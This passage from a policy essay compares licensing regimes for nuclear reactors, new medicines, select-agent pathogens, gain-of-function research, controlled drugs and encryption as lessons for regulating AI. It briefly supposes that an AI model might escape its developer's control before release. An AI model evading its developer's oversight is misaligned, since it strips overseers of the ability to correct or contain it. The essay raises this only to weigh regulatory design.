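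The case for liability also depends on people surviving the harm and learning from it, and on the company responsible being able to pay for it. In the main model, the harm is at most twice the benefit of a single advance, and society can abandon the technology afterwards. Neither assumption holds for a catastrophe. A company cannot pay damages larger than everything it owns, so liability for a trillion-dollar disaster deters it little more than the threat of bankruptcy would. If a disaster killed everyone, no court could award damages and nobody could learn from the mistake.

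Liability is better suited to smaller harms that come first, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. Making companies pay for these harms would give them a reason to be careful before a more dangerous capability arrives. Liability would prevent a catastrophe only if the precautions that stop small incidents also work against large ones.

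## Licences to build and sell: nuclear reactors and medicines

American law has required licences for civilian nuclear reactors since the 1950s and for new medicines since 1938, so both regimes have a long record. Both are fairly coarse, because in each, developers of good and bad products file the same kind of application with the same agency, which only then tries to tell the products apart. Licensing improves the mix of products if it reduces dangerous or useless ones by a larger proportion than good ones.

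### How an American reactor gets its licence

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian reactors in the United States. Under its older procedure, a company needs a construction permit and then an operating licence. The permit application gives a preliminary account of the design, the site and the accidents that could happen there. NRC staff question the company, an independent committee of experts reviews the safety case, and the commissioners decide after a hearing. During construction the company applies for the operating licence, and the staff review the plant again, this time using the final design. If the rules change between the two approvals, the company may have to rebuild parts of a half-finished plant.

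The NRC added another route in 1989 to reduce that danger. Under this route, the NRC can certify a standard design in advance and approve a site separately. A power company can then apply for a single licence to build and operate the plant. Before the company loads fuel, the NRC checks that the plant matches the licence. On either route, applicants pay by the hour for the reviewers' time.

Most of the detailed rules are written for light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the fuel and sustain the reaction. One rule, for example, limits how hot the metal tubes around the fuel may get if the cooling water escapes. A reactor that dissolves its fuel in molten salt has no such tubes, so its designer must work out which rules don't fit, ask for exemptions and propose another way to prove the plant safe. This often requires test data that nobody has collected yet. A company that builds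 a familiar design can reuse arguments the NRC has already accepted.

The burden is therefore heaviest for the most unusual designs, including some that their designers claim cannot melt down. But the review is meant to test such claims, so delaying these designs does not always delay safer technology.

NuScale, an Oregon company, applied for certification of a small reactor at the end of 2016. The design uses ordinary water, so it fits the rules better than most new designs do. It is also supposed to cool itself in an emergency without pumps or operators, and NuScale obtained an exemption from the usual requirement for safety-grade backup electricity. NuScale says it spent more than $500 million and two million hours of work on the application. NRC staff finished their safety review in August 2020, and the certification took effect in February 2023. By then NuScale had redesigned the reactor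 to produce 77 megawatts instead of 50, which required a new approval. The NRC granted it in May 2025, after a formal review of less than two years.

Nobody has built the certified version of NuScale's reactor. The first project, in Idaho, was cancelled in November 2023 because too few utilities had signed up for its electricity, whose target price had risen from $58 to $89 per megawatt-hour. Even if this project had paid for the entire certification, that would have been only about 5 percent of the plant's estimated $9.3 billion cost. Licensing took NuScale years, but the price of the plant did more to stop the project.

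### What made American reactors expensive

Cost records only partly support the claim, made by some defenders of an AI pause, that regulation is why American utilities began almost no new reactors for 35 years.

In *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) concluded that nuclear power has no inherent tendency to become more expensive. They studied 349 reactors in seven countries, 58 percent of all those ever built. Costs rose steeply in the United States but much more slowly in many other countries, and in some places and periods they fell. If costs had risen everywhere, the technology itself might have been the cause.

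Their figures are overnight costs, meaning what a plant would cost if it were built overnight, with no interest to pay. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, object that this leaves out part of the real cost. They accuse Lovering and colleagues of selecting data, for instance by ignoring problems with the French figures. They also consider the data on early experimental and demonstration reactors misleading. Such reactors can be unusually expensive for the power they produce, which would make later ones look like an improvement.

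The objection about interest matters most here, because licensing adds delay as well as work. Suppose a reactor has an overnight cost of $5 billion and the company spends it evenly during construction.

| Interest rate | Interest if construction takes 5 years | Interest if construction takes 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | $0.7 billion | $1.4 billion |
| 10 percent | $1.4 billion | $3.4 billion |

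A five-year delay adds $0.7 billion at the lower interest rate and about $2 billion at the higher one, although the overnight cost is the same in every case. Regulators may cause the delay, but the amount it adds also depends on the interest rate, which they don't set.

The international comparison suggests that something about the United States made its reactors expensive, but doesn't show what. The Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, by a co-author of the 349-reactor study, points to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. About a third of the American fleet was under construction at the time, and delays and costs rose dramatically afterwards.

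Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, looked for causes inside the plants. They first examined the overnight costs of 107 American reactors and found that costs more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. Costs also rose within each of the four most common standard designs as companies built more plants, and in three of the four, the first plant was the cheapest.

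They then split the cost of one standard plant into 61 accounts, such as the turbine or the supervision of workers, and compared 1976 with 1987. Indirect costs, mainly engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, made up 72 percent of the increase. The government database behind these figures listed several causes for this, including rapid growth in safety rules, designers' reactions to them, constant rework and low morale.

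Eash-Gates and colleagues modelled the cost of a reactor's containment building, the steel and concrete shell that keeps radioactive material inside during an accident. The cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and they attributed about 30 percent of the increase to safety compliance that interfered directly with construction, such as on-site inspections and quality checks.

Much of the rest came from poor productivity and changes in design. The amount of steel and concrete that workers installed per hour fell five or six times faster than in American construction generally. In one survey, skilled workers were unproductive for 75 percent of their scheduled hours, mostly because they lacked tools or materials, worked in crowded spaces or had to wait for other crews. A newer Westinghouse design needed a steel shell five times thicker than the older design's, partly so that air could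 cool the building without pumps. This was a safety tax in the sense used earlier, since a design intended to be safer needed more material and labour.

The 30 percent figure is a rough estimate that covers only direct interference. It leaves out the influence of safety rules on designs and any damage they may have done to morale. Eash-Gates and colleagues had to use engineering judgement to assign each change to a cause. Direct spending on the containment building was 3 or 4 percent of a plant's total cost in 1976 and 1987. Still, their results make it hard to blame regulation for all of the rise in costs, or to dismiss it as a cause.

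Neither study measures how much of the collapse in reactor orders came from weak demand. American electricity use grew much more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, so utilities needed fewer plants than they had planned, and high interest rates made the most expensive plants especially unattractive. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978. The Three Mile Island accident may have hastened some of those cancellations, but utilities had already stopped ordering reactors by then.

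None of this shows that the licence held back dangerous reactors proportionally more than safe ones. It probably prevented some accidents, which nobody can count, but it also made new designs harder to introduce. Utilities that gave up on reactors often burned coal instead, and coal's air pollution kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does. A strict licence for one technology can therefore increase total harm if the main alternative is more dangerous and easier to build.

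### Recent changes to the reactor licence

Congress and the president have since tried to speed up licensing. The ADVANCE Act of July 2024 told the NRC to revise its mission so that licensing does not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. It also lowered the hourly fees for developers of advanced reactors, by more than half at the NRC's current rates. For some applications to use an already approved design at an existing nuclear site, it set a 25-month timetable.

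An executive order of May 2025 went further, telling the NRC to decide on any application for a new reactor within 18 months and to rewrite its regulations, with final versions due by November 2026. It also asked the agency to reconsider its assumption that even the smallest dose of radiation carries some risk. A companion order created a way for companies to test reactors with permission from the Department of Energy, without an NRC licence.

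A 2019 law required the NRC to write licensing rules that did not depend on the type of reactor. The resulting rules, known as Part 53, are not written around the equipment of a water-cooled plant. They set safety goals and let applicants show how their designs meet them.

Lower fees and Part 53 are selective changes because they mostly help new designs. The 18-month deadline is coarse. It saves the most time for unusual designs, whose reviews would otherwise take longest, but reviewers also understand those designs least. No commercial power plant has yet gone from application to operation under the new deadlines, so there is no evidence of their effect on cost or safety.

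### Weapons outside the licence

Civilian licensing did little to slow the most dangerous use of nuclear technology. The American government designed, built and tested nuclear weapons without a licence from the civilian regulator. It kept developing and testing warheads during the decades when private companies began almost no new power plants.

Civilian rules did help in a narrower way, by requiring licensed companies to guard and account for material that could be used in weapons and to get permission to export it. Treaties, alliances, cost and domestic politics did much more than American reactor licences to make states abandon most of the 30 or more weapons programmes they began or considered. An AI licence that exempted military projects could have the same gap.

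### What the 1962 drug law changed

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed the safety of new American medicines since 1938. Under the original law, a company could start selling a drug unless the FDA objected within a fixed period. Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings in 1959 because he thought companies were making small changes to existing drugs, patenting them and using exaggerated advertising to persuade doctors to pay high prices for them.

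His proposals became law in 1962 after the thalidomide disaster, in which a sedative taken during pregnancy caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mainly in Europe. The new law made four main changes:

- A company had to prove that a drug was effective for its stated use as well as safe.
- The FDA no longer had to decide within a fixed period.
- A company had to submit its plans before testing a drug on people, and the FDA could change or stop the tests.
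- Advertisements could claim only the effects that the company had established before the FDA, and had to mention side effects.

The third change applied to research as well as sales. Companies use human trials to learn whether a drug is dangerous, so the law put a regulator in charge of some of the work that produces safety knowledge.

Thalidomide is weak evidence for the 1962 rules. The FDA was still reviewing the drug under the old law when news of the birth defects arrived. The Cato Institute (2024), a free-market think tank, cites two drug researchers who believe the 1962 rules would not have kept it off the American market. The slow review protected most Americans because it gave doctors elsewhere time to discover the harm. The United States learned by waiting, but this required other countries to use the drug first. A country that waits while others build a dangerous AI system may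 learn from their mistakes in the same way, if the harm stays within those other countries' borders.

### Peltzman's count of new drugs

Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, asked whether the 1962 law had given patients better drugs or just fewer of them. He counted new chemical entities, medicines with a single active ingredient that nobody had sold before. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

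Some of that fall might have happened anyway, so Peltzman estimated how many drugs companies would have introduced without the law. He assumed that they develop more drugs when they expect a larger market, and that each year they close part of the gap between the number of drugs they want on the market and the number already there. He fitted this model to data from 1948 to 1962, measuring the market by prescriptions and spending on doctors. The model explained about 80 percent of the variation in new drugs. For later years, it predicted an average of 41 new drugs a year, 25 more than companies introduced. Peltzman attributed the entire difference to the law.

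He also estimated that the law had doubled the cost of developing a drug and delayed its sale by at least two years. He weighed the value of the missing drugs against the money saved on ineffective ones, and concluded that the net loss to patients was about the same as from a 5 to 10 percent tax on prescriptions.

### Did the law mainly stop bad drugs?

The overall fall doesn't show whether the law kept out useless drugs more than useful ones. If companies had been selling many useless drugs before 1962, the market share of new drugs should have fallen after a few years as doctors stopped prescribing the useless ones. But drugs introduced from 1960 to 1962 had an average market share of 8.3 percent after one year and the same share after four. Peltzman took this as evidence that few of them had been useless.

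He then looked for evidence from buyers and committees with more expertise. Hospitals at first bought much less of the pre-1962 drugs than other customers did, as one would expect if specialists were less swayed by advertising. But after four years the drugs' share of hospital sales had doubled, almost reaching their share elsewhere. Illinois and California kept lists of the medicines their public programmes would pay for. Illinois listed 31 percent of the drugs introduced from 1946 to 1962 and 27 percent of those introduced from 1964 to 1970. California listed 43 percent and 29 percent. If the law had mainly removed useless drugs, the states should have listed a larger share of the newer drugs than of the older ones.

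A third source suggests the opposite. The American Medical Association had published assessments of 80 drugs introduced from 1960 to 1962 and 94 introduced from 1964 to 1970. Peltzman called a drug doubtful if the association questioned whether it worked, or if a cheaper drug seemed to work at least as well. Sixteen of the older drugs (20 percent) were doubtful, compared with 9 of the newer ones (just under 10 percent). A difference this large would arise by chance about 7 percent of the time.

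These figures allow a direct test of relative pace. The table assumes that the drugs the association did not assess were doubtful as often as those it did. The last two rows are Peltzman's own estimates, adjusted to the size of the 1970 market.

| Yearly figure | Before the law | After the law | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful new drugs | 7.4 | 1.5 | 79% |
| Other new drugs | 29.6 | 14.6 | 51% |
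| Money wasted on doubtful new drugs | $17.3 million | $3.4 million | 80% |
| Value of new drugs to patients, after cost | $42.6 million | $9.9 million | 77% |

The law looks selective when judged by the number of drugs, because doubtful drugs fell by much more than the rest. But waste and value, measured in money, fell by almost the same proportion. Peltzman relied on the monetary measure and suggested that an arbitrary quota on new drugs would have produced much the same results.

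Even on the more favourable figures, a selective rule can keep out many good products. If the law caused the whole change, companies introduced about six fewer doubtful drugs a year and 15 fewer good ones. The proportion of good drugs improved, but patients lost two or three good drugs for every doubtful one they avoided. People could reasonably accept that trade if the bad product might cause a catastrophe, but it is harder to defend when the bad product mostly wastes money.

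Peltzman's evidence has several weaknesses. Steady sales are poor evidence that a drug works, because doctors often can't tell whether the drug helped or the patient would have recovered anyway, which is why trials include a comparison group. The medical association also had more time to find fault with the older drugs. Peltzman measured ineffectiveness in this study and left safety to his other work, so the study offers little evidence about whether the law stopped dangerous drugs.

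It also left combinations of existing drugs out of most of the analysis. These products far outnumbered new chemical entities, and medical experts were especially critical of them. The FDA and the National Academy of Sciences reviewed medicines approved before 1962, and by 1984 the FDA had classed 1,051 of 3,443 products as ineffective. That is a much larger problem than Peltzman found among new chemical entities. But the law does not seem to have singled out combinations and copies either. Their number fell by about 61 percent between 1959–62 and 1963–70, while new chemical entities fell by 63 percent.

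### Britain as a comparison

Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978), in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, criticised Peltzman for blaming the law for everything his model couldn't explain. Companies might have run out of easy discoveries after the successes of the 1950s. Better science might have led them to do more safety tests without being told to. Thalidomide might also have made doctors and companies more cautious even without the law.

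Comparing the United States with Britain is one way to separate these causes, since they should have affected both countries. British firms also did a great deal of drug research. Britain began reviewing drugs for safety before sale in 1963, as the United States already did, but didn't require proof that a drug worked until 1971. Grabowski and colleagues compared how many new drugs each country's laboratories discovered and brought to market per million dollars of research, allowing about five years between the spending and the drug.

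| Period | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 0.232 | 0.408 |
| 1962–66 | 0.054 | 0.232 |
| 1966–70 | 0.039 | 0.144 |
| 1970–74 | 0.029 | 0.061 |

By 1966–70, output per million dollars had fallen to about a sixth of its starting level in the United States and a third in Britain. The British fall shows that something other than the American law was making drugs harder to develop, but the American fall was about twice as steep. In a fuller statistical analysis, Grabowski and colleagues estimated that tighter regulation had multiplied the cost of a new American drug by 1.8 to 2.3 and accounted for more than a third of the total increase in cost.

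Those estimates are probably too low, because they treat the whole British decline as unrelated to regulation. British firms wanted to sell in America, so the American law raised their costs too. Britain's output fell much faster than America's in the early 1970s, after Britain began to require proof of effectiveness. That timing fits the theory that such rules reduce innovation. But American firms were also moving more of their research abroad by then, which makes the two countries harder to compare.

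The British comparison is good evidence that the law slowed drug development, but weaker evidence about which drugs it slowed. The head of the FDA argued in 1974 that the number of truly important new drugs had stayed about the same for 22 years. If so, the law would have mostly held back less important drugs. Grabowski and colleagues replied that most academic lists of important drugs showed a clear decline. New drugs' share of the market had also fallen, from 20 percent for drugs introduced in 1957–1961 to 5.5 percent for those introduced in 1967–1971. But market share is an imperfect measure of importance, since even a cure for a rare disease would have a tiny share.

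### Where the remaining research went

Approval rules can also change what companies study. According to an older paper from the Cato Institute, the cost of developing a drug had reached about $24 million by 1976, 10 to 20 times its level in the early 1960s. Much of that cost is the same however many people will take the drug, so companies have a reason to prefer drugs for common diseases.

Peltzman's data fit this explanation. The average market that an important new drug entered made up 1.8 percent of all prescriptions before the law and 3.5 percent after it. A licence with a high fixed cost can therefore steer research towards large markets without anyone intending it, even though a large market is not evidence that a drug is safer or more useful.

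Congress later tried to correct part of this with the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which offered tax credits and seven years of exclusive sales to companies that developed drugs for rare diseases. The Act added a selective incentive to a fairly coarse rule, and it was practical because officials can count how many people have a disease. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the FDA gave vaccines priority and authorised the first ones in less than a year, while still requiring large trials. Here too, officials could easily recognise the protective product.

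AI regulators would often find this harder, because one experiment can advance both safety and capabilities. They would also have to act earlier, since an AI model may escape its developer's control before anyone has applied to sell it. The FDA can protect most of the public by controlling trials and sales, because an untested medicine mainly harms the people who take it and, as with thalidomide, their unborn children.

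## Licences to do research: pathogens, controlled drugs and security software

Governments sometimes restrict research itself when a danger can begin in the laboratory, long before anyone has a product to sell. This is awkward because protective and dangerous work often use the same materials. A vaccine developer and a terrorist may want the same bacterium, and a programmer fixing a security flaw may need the same attack code as a criminal exploiting it.

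### Anthrax and Ebola after 2001

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with ties to a white supremacist group, ordered three vials of plague bacteria after telling the supplier that his home was a laboratory. Morse (2015) recounts in *Pathogen Security* that no law stopped Harris from owning them, and he eventually pleaded guilty to wire fraud. Congress responded in 1996 by ordering a list of dangerous microbes and toxins, known as select agents. Morse, who worked at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, helped design the first rules, which covered only laboratories that shipped or received a select agent.

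In 2001, anthrax spores sent through the American post infected 22 people and killed five of them. The FBI asked the CDC for a list of every laboratory that held anthrax. The list was probably incomplete, because laboratories that had kept their samples since before 1997 had never needed to register.

Congress then passed two laws that covered possession as well as transfer. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 barred certain people, including anyone with a serious criminal conviction, from handling select agents. The Bioterrorism Preparedness Act of 2002 made laboratories register what they held, secure it and submit each worker's fingerprints for a background check. These rules were coarse because they applied to anyone who handled a listed agent, whatever the research was for.

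Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, examined whether the two laws affected research into anthrax and Ebola. They compared the number of scientific papers with research funding, excluding papers that the laws would not affect, such as reviews of earlier work. They did the same for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the laws did not cover.

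| Subject of research | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Fall | Cost per paper multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 82% | 5.7 |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 57% | 2.3 |
| *Klebsiella* (not covered) | 26 | 17 | 35% | 1.5 |

*Klebsiella* papers also became more expensive, so something other than the security laws was raising costs. If it raised them by the same factor for all three subjects, the remaining increase was about 3.7-fold for anthrax and 1.5-fold for Ebola.

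Even these smaller figures may exaggerate the effect of the laws. Morse points out that the comparison does not account for the type of research. Experiments on animals in high-security laboratories are expensive, and the price of the animals had risen. Universities were also making scientists pay more of their own salaries from grants. Funding for research on select agents rose steeply after the anthrax letters, and a sudden increase often pays for buildings and new staff long before it produces papers. That would explain why the figures were worst for anthrax, though Ebola laboratories may also have needed fewer changes because their security was already strict.

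Researchers' own accounts suggest that the laws were a cause. Grant reports in *Biosecurity laws hobble research* that some told Elizabeth Casman, who led the study, that paperwork had doubled the time their work took. Others had spent research money on cameras, guards and walls. Lisa Hensley, a virologist at an army laboratory, said that in 1998 she had waited about a month for clearance to enter its most secure area, but that new staff now needed six to nine months to begin training in a less secure one. Her laboratory had also spent nine months trying to get a virus sample from Germany, taken from an American soldier whom the virus had killed.

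Yet the total number of papers on anthrax and Ebola rose after 2002, because funding grew more than efficiency fell. CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act* (2010) reports that Dias and colleagues found no mass departure of American scientists and no harm to collaboration between American institutions. Collaboration with foreign scientists fell for anthrax but not for Ebola. Many new scientists entered the field, though a lot of them soon left.

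It is harder to tell whether the laws reduced the danger. Laboratories reported no thefts of select agents between 2004 and 2010, and only one confirmed loss in 3,412 shipments, but nobody has comparable figures for the years before registration, when thefts were presumably also rare. A trained person can also isolate many of these microbes from nature. The laws probably made it much harder for someone like Harris to order a pathogen by post, but investigators traced the spores in the 2001 letters to a federal laboratory, where the danger came from people who already had access.

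The boom in protective research greatly increased the number of people with such access. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which criticised the expansion, counted more than 14,000 people with government approval to work with select agents, 7,200 of them with anthrax. Experienced anthrax researchers said they no longer knew everyone in their field. Extra funding can therefore offset the burden a coarse rule puts on protective research, but it may add to the danger if the research itself is risky.

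The government later made the rules more selective. In 2010 the president ordered officials to identify the agents that posed the greatest risk, and they chose 13 from a list that contained 65 when Morse wrote. Laboratories holding any of the 13 had to add alarms, extra physical barriers and continuing checks on staff. The reform did less to ease the existing rules for the other agents.

In one survey, 93 percent of scientists agreed that the government should regulate these agents, and respondents rated the background check as the most effective requirement. But a quarter thought the inventory rules were useless. A researcher needs a background check only occasionally, but must update an inventory whenever a sample moves, and exact counts offer poor protection because a thief could take a tiny amount of a microbe and grow more.

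### The virus experiments that stopped in 2014

The select agent rules govern who may hold a microbe. In October 2014 the American government restricted what scientists could do with influenza, SARS and MERS, a coronavirus that was infecting people in the Middle East. It stopped releasing money for experiments likely to make these viruses more harmful to mammals or more contagious among them through the air. Such experiments are a form of gain-of-function research, which gives an organism a new or stronger ability.

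Accidents in federal laboratories earlier that year had prompted the pause. The U.S. Government (2014) said it would use the time to weigh the risks and benefits of such experiments and write a permanent policy. Work under government contracts had to stop, and the government asked scientists with existing grants to stop voluntarily.

The guidance exempted tests on natural viruses, experiments with isolated genes, computer modelling and most monitoring of influenza. The head of a funding agency could also exempt a project that was "urgently necessary to protect public health or national security".

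The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American medical research, first identified 18 projects that might be affected, and the number later rose to 21. The Blaze (2017), citing the New York Times, reported that ten of them received exemptions, five for work on influenza and five for work on MERS.

The MERS exemptions show how dangerous and protective work can overlap. Researchers need infected animals to test treatments and vaccines, but the natural virus did not make mice or other small animals ill. As Discover magazine explains, one solution was to adapt the virus to the animal. That makes it more harmful to a mammal, which the pause was meant to prevent. KCUR (2014) quoted Matthew Frieman, a MERS researcher at the University of Maryland, as saying that this was potentially the worst time for a pause because new cases were still appearing.

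The first instructions also went further than the policy required. Stacey Schultz-Cherry, an influenza researcher, told a government advisory committee that the stop-work order she received covered monitoring of viruses already circulating. The guidance published the following month said such monitoring should continue.

Officials could also err in the other direction. U.S. Right to Know describes one case in *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*. The research group EcoHealth Alliance proposed inserting fragments of bat coronaviruses into MERS. NIH staff sent the plan to a committee, which decided that the pause didn't apply. U.S. Right to Know campaigns against this kind of research, but the case shows how much the decision depended on a prediction. The pause applied only if officials expected the experiment to produce a more dangerous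 virus, and the experiment was meant partly to find out what the new virus would do.

The government planned to finish its review in 12 months but took 38. In December 2017 it replaced the pause with case-by-case review of the riskiest experiments. The NZ Herald reported that one bird flu researcher warned his wife during the pause that he might have to leave academic research.

Supporters and critics of the research disagree about how much protection the world lost. Some scientists say earlier bird flu experiments taught them which mutations to look for in wild viruses and helped them choose vaccine targets. Critics think a laboratory accident could start the pandemic that the research is supposed to prevent. There is no agreed way to compare these claims, so nobody can say whether the 11 projects without exemptions were mostly dangerous or mostly protective.

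The pause also left privately funded and foreign laboratories free to continue. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that scientists with American affiliations contributed to about half of the relevant papers published between 2000 and mid-2022. It also found that research to weaken viruses uses the same procedures as research to strengthen them, often in the same study. Weakened viruses can be used as vaccines, so a rule against the procedures would stop some protective work.

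### The 2025 order and the policy that replaced it

On 5 May 2025, President Trump halted a wider range of experiments with an executive order that suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until the government had written a new policy. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, a 2024 policy was due to take effect the day after the order, and universities had already prepared for it.

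News reports that summer said the NIH had asked scientists to suspend about 40 projects. Some of these were on tuberculosis, which already kills more than a million people a year. GHTC, a coalition that lobbies for global health research, complains in its statement *The American brain drain* that the restrictions covered studies leading experts considered safe.

The order allowed 120 days for the new policy. Reason (2025) reported that the White House missed this deadline and that a geneticist who had advised the NIH saw no practical reason for the delay. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is dated 20 July 2026, more than 14 months after the order.

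| | 2014 pause | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Organisms | Influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | Any microbe or biological toxin |
| Experiments without funding | Those likely to make a virus more harmful or contagious in mammals | Those that could seriously harm society and seek, achieve or substantially risk one of seven results, such as drug resistance or a wider range of hosts |
| Doubtful cases | The funding agency decides | An independent panel reviews them, normally within 90 days |
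| Urgent cases | The head of an agency may exempt them | The panel reviews them within 30 days |
| Computer work | Spared | Mostly spared |

*New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes this as a move from a list of regulated pathogens to a test based on possible consequences. The new test can cover a dangerous organism that nobody thought to list, but scientists find it harder to know in advance whether it applies to their work. For example, researchers may grow drug-resistant bacteria to learn how resistance develops and how to overcome it. Resistance is one of the seven results, so what happens to the project depends on whether a panel thinks it could also seriously harm society.

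Scientists must declare in writing whether their work is dangerous or potentially dangerous, and they can lose federal funding for up to five years if the declaration is false. Declaring a harmless project as risky means extra paperwork and a delay of perhaps 90 days. Many scientists will therefore err towards declaring their work risky or choose other subjects, and those most worried about breaking the rules will probably give up the most research.

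The policy says it doesn't prohibit developing essential medical products or defences against biological weapons. Its fast review is open to work that responds to a declared health or farming emergency, or that is critical to national security. But most preparation for a pandemic has to happen before anyone declares an emergency, so some work that might reduce a pandemic's harm would go through the slower review. Experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) fear that the restrictions will leave the country less prepared.

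The policy also allows some work that could be dangerous. Scientists may use software to design new forms of microbes unless the work involves a foreign country, organisation or person on a government list. Federally funded scientists would, however, need a review before making a risky design in the laboratory. The ban covers only federally funded work, and the government says it would need new legislation to stop private work.

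The suspension of potentially dangerous research remains in force until agencies have issued their own guidance and the review system is running. The policy gave agencies 180 days, until mid-January 2027. A project that stopped in May 2025 could therefore wait 20 months before a panel begins to consider it.

### Controlled drugs

International treaties of 1961 and 1971 require governments to control drugs such as cannabis and LSD, and national laws sort these drugs into schedules. The strictest American category, Schedule I, is for drugs that the government considers open to abuse and without accepted medical use. Scientists need a special licence, secure storage and an approved supplier to study them.

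David Nutt, Leslie King and David Nichols (2013) argued in *Effects of Schedule I drug laws on neuroscience research and treatment innovation* that these rules had made some research almost impossible, mainly research on cannabis, MDMA (ecstasy) and psychedelics such as LSD and psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms. These drugs looked promising as treatments for conditions including depression and post-traumatic stress. British hospitals could keep heroin, which doctors use as a painkiller, without the special licence they needed for psilocybin. Nutt (2015), in *Illegal Drugs Laws*, describes the result as in effect a ban of more than 50 years "in the vain hope that this will stop recreational use".

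Placing a drug in the strictest schedule can also help keep it there. A drug belongs in that schedule partly because it has no accepted medical use, and scientists need trials to establish one, but the schedule makes those trials slow and expensive.

By the late 1960s, scientists had published more than a thousand papers on psychedelic treatment, covering about 40,000 patients. Research on patients then almost stopped for a generation. The drug schedules may not be the only cause. The historian Matthew Oram points to the 1962 drug law, which required proof that treatments worked. Supporters of LSD therapy struggled to provide this, partly because patients can usually tell whether they have received LSD or a dummy pill. The drug's manufacturer also stopped supplying it in 1965, after recreational use had damaged its reputation.

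Recreational use was much more resilient. In a 1975 survey of American final-year school pupils, about 7 percent said they had taken LSD in the previous year. The figure was nearly 9 percent in 1996, then dropped to about 2 percent by 2003, after federal agents shut down a major producer. Nobody knows how many pupils would have taken LSD if it had been legal, but the later fall suggests that policing manufacturers may reduce use. Policing manufacturers doesn't require strict limits on hospitals, which hold very little of the drug.

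Legitimate research has sometimes contributed to the danger. Timothy Leary, who ran psychedelic experiments at Harvard in the early 1960s, became the most famous promoter of recreational LSD. In 2011 Nichols, who co-wrote the 2013 paper, described a more troubling case. Illegal manufacturers read his paper on an amphetamine-like compound, then made and sold it, and several people died. Schedule I would not have prevented this, because nobody had yet added the compound to it.

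Since 2013, governments have relaxed some research rules without legalising recreational use. Britain moved cannabis-based medicines to a less strict schedule in 2018. A 2022 American law set deadlines for decisions on cannabis research, and a 2025 law against fentanyl also simplified registration for many studies of Schedule I drugs. Australia has let approved psychiatrists prescribe MDMA and psilocybin for certain conditions since 2023. Researchers had already begun to make progress under the old rules, often with money from private donors. In 2018 the FDA gave psilocybin a status meant to speed up its development, and in 2024 it declined to approve MDMA therapy without another trial. The licences evidently delayed this research but did not prevent it.

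New synthetic drugs raise the same problem more quickly. *How can we facilitate research on the risks and potential benefits*, published in June 2026, reports that countries have detected more than 1,400 of them since 2009. Governments often put these drugs in the strictest schedule, sometimes without formally assessing their risks. This may hold back research on possible treatments, but it also restricts the studies of addiction and heart damage that doctors need to help people who have already taken them.

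Britain's government responded in 2015 by proposing an unusually coarse rule, which would ban almost anything that affected a person's mental functioning or emotional state. *Banning Psychoactive Substances* (2015), an editorial in a medical journal, warned that this could hinder psychiatric research. The 2016 law exempted medical treatment and approved scientific research. A government review two years later found that shops had largely stopped selling the drugs openly, although some of the trade had moved to street dealers.

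### Weakened encryption

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. An attacker without the key can try every possible key, so longer keys are safer. A 40-bit key has about a trillion values, and a 128-bit key has roughly 3 × 10²⁶ times as many.

Until the end of 1996, American law treated most encryption software as a military product, and companies needed a licence to export it. The aim was to let American intelligence agencies keep reading foreign messages. Companies could usually get permission to export products with 40-bit keys, so they made weaker versions for foreign customers. In 1995 a French researcher broke a message protected by one of these versions in eight days, using spare time on about 120 computers.

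The controls affected research as well as products. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, wanted to publish an encryption method he had invented. Officials told him he needed an arms exporter's licence to put the program on the internet. He sued, and in 1999 a federal appeals court agreed that the restriction violated his freedom of speech.

The government exempted some users, and from 1997 it allowed approved banks to use strong encryption with foreign customers. Banks were easy to identify and had an obvious need. Hospitals, small businesses and ordinary people also needed protection but had less influence.

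The benefit to intelligence agencies is hard to judge because most of the evidence is secret. A National Research Council committee found in 1996 that the controls had helped delay the spread of strong encryption abroad, but recommended relaxing them. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. A careful foreign criminal could buy one of those, while people who used whatever came with their computer had weak protection.

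The American government lifted most of the restrictions in 2000, but programmers left the weakened ciphers in their software so that new programs could still work with old ones. In 2015, two groups of researchers showed that attackers could make many browsers and websites fall back on this weak encryption, then read or alter supposedly secure data. The affected sites included some of the government's own. The restrictions on this protective technology were still harming Americans as well as foreigners 15 years after officials had abandoned them.

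### The 2013 controls on intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among about 40 countries to control exports of weapons and of products with both civilian and military uses. In December 2013 its members added tools for intrusion software to the list of controlled products. Intrusion software gets past a device's defences to take data or change how the device works. The members wanted to stop companies from selling spyware to governments that used it against journalists and dissidents.

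The new controls covered products for creating, delivering or operating intrusion software, and technical knowledge for developing it. They did not cover intrusion software itself, because a victim might then break the law by carrying an infected laptop abroad.

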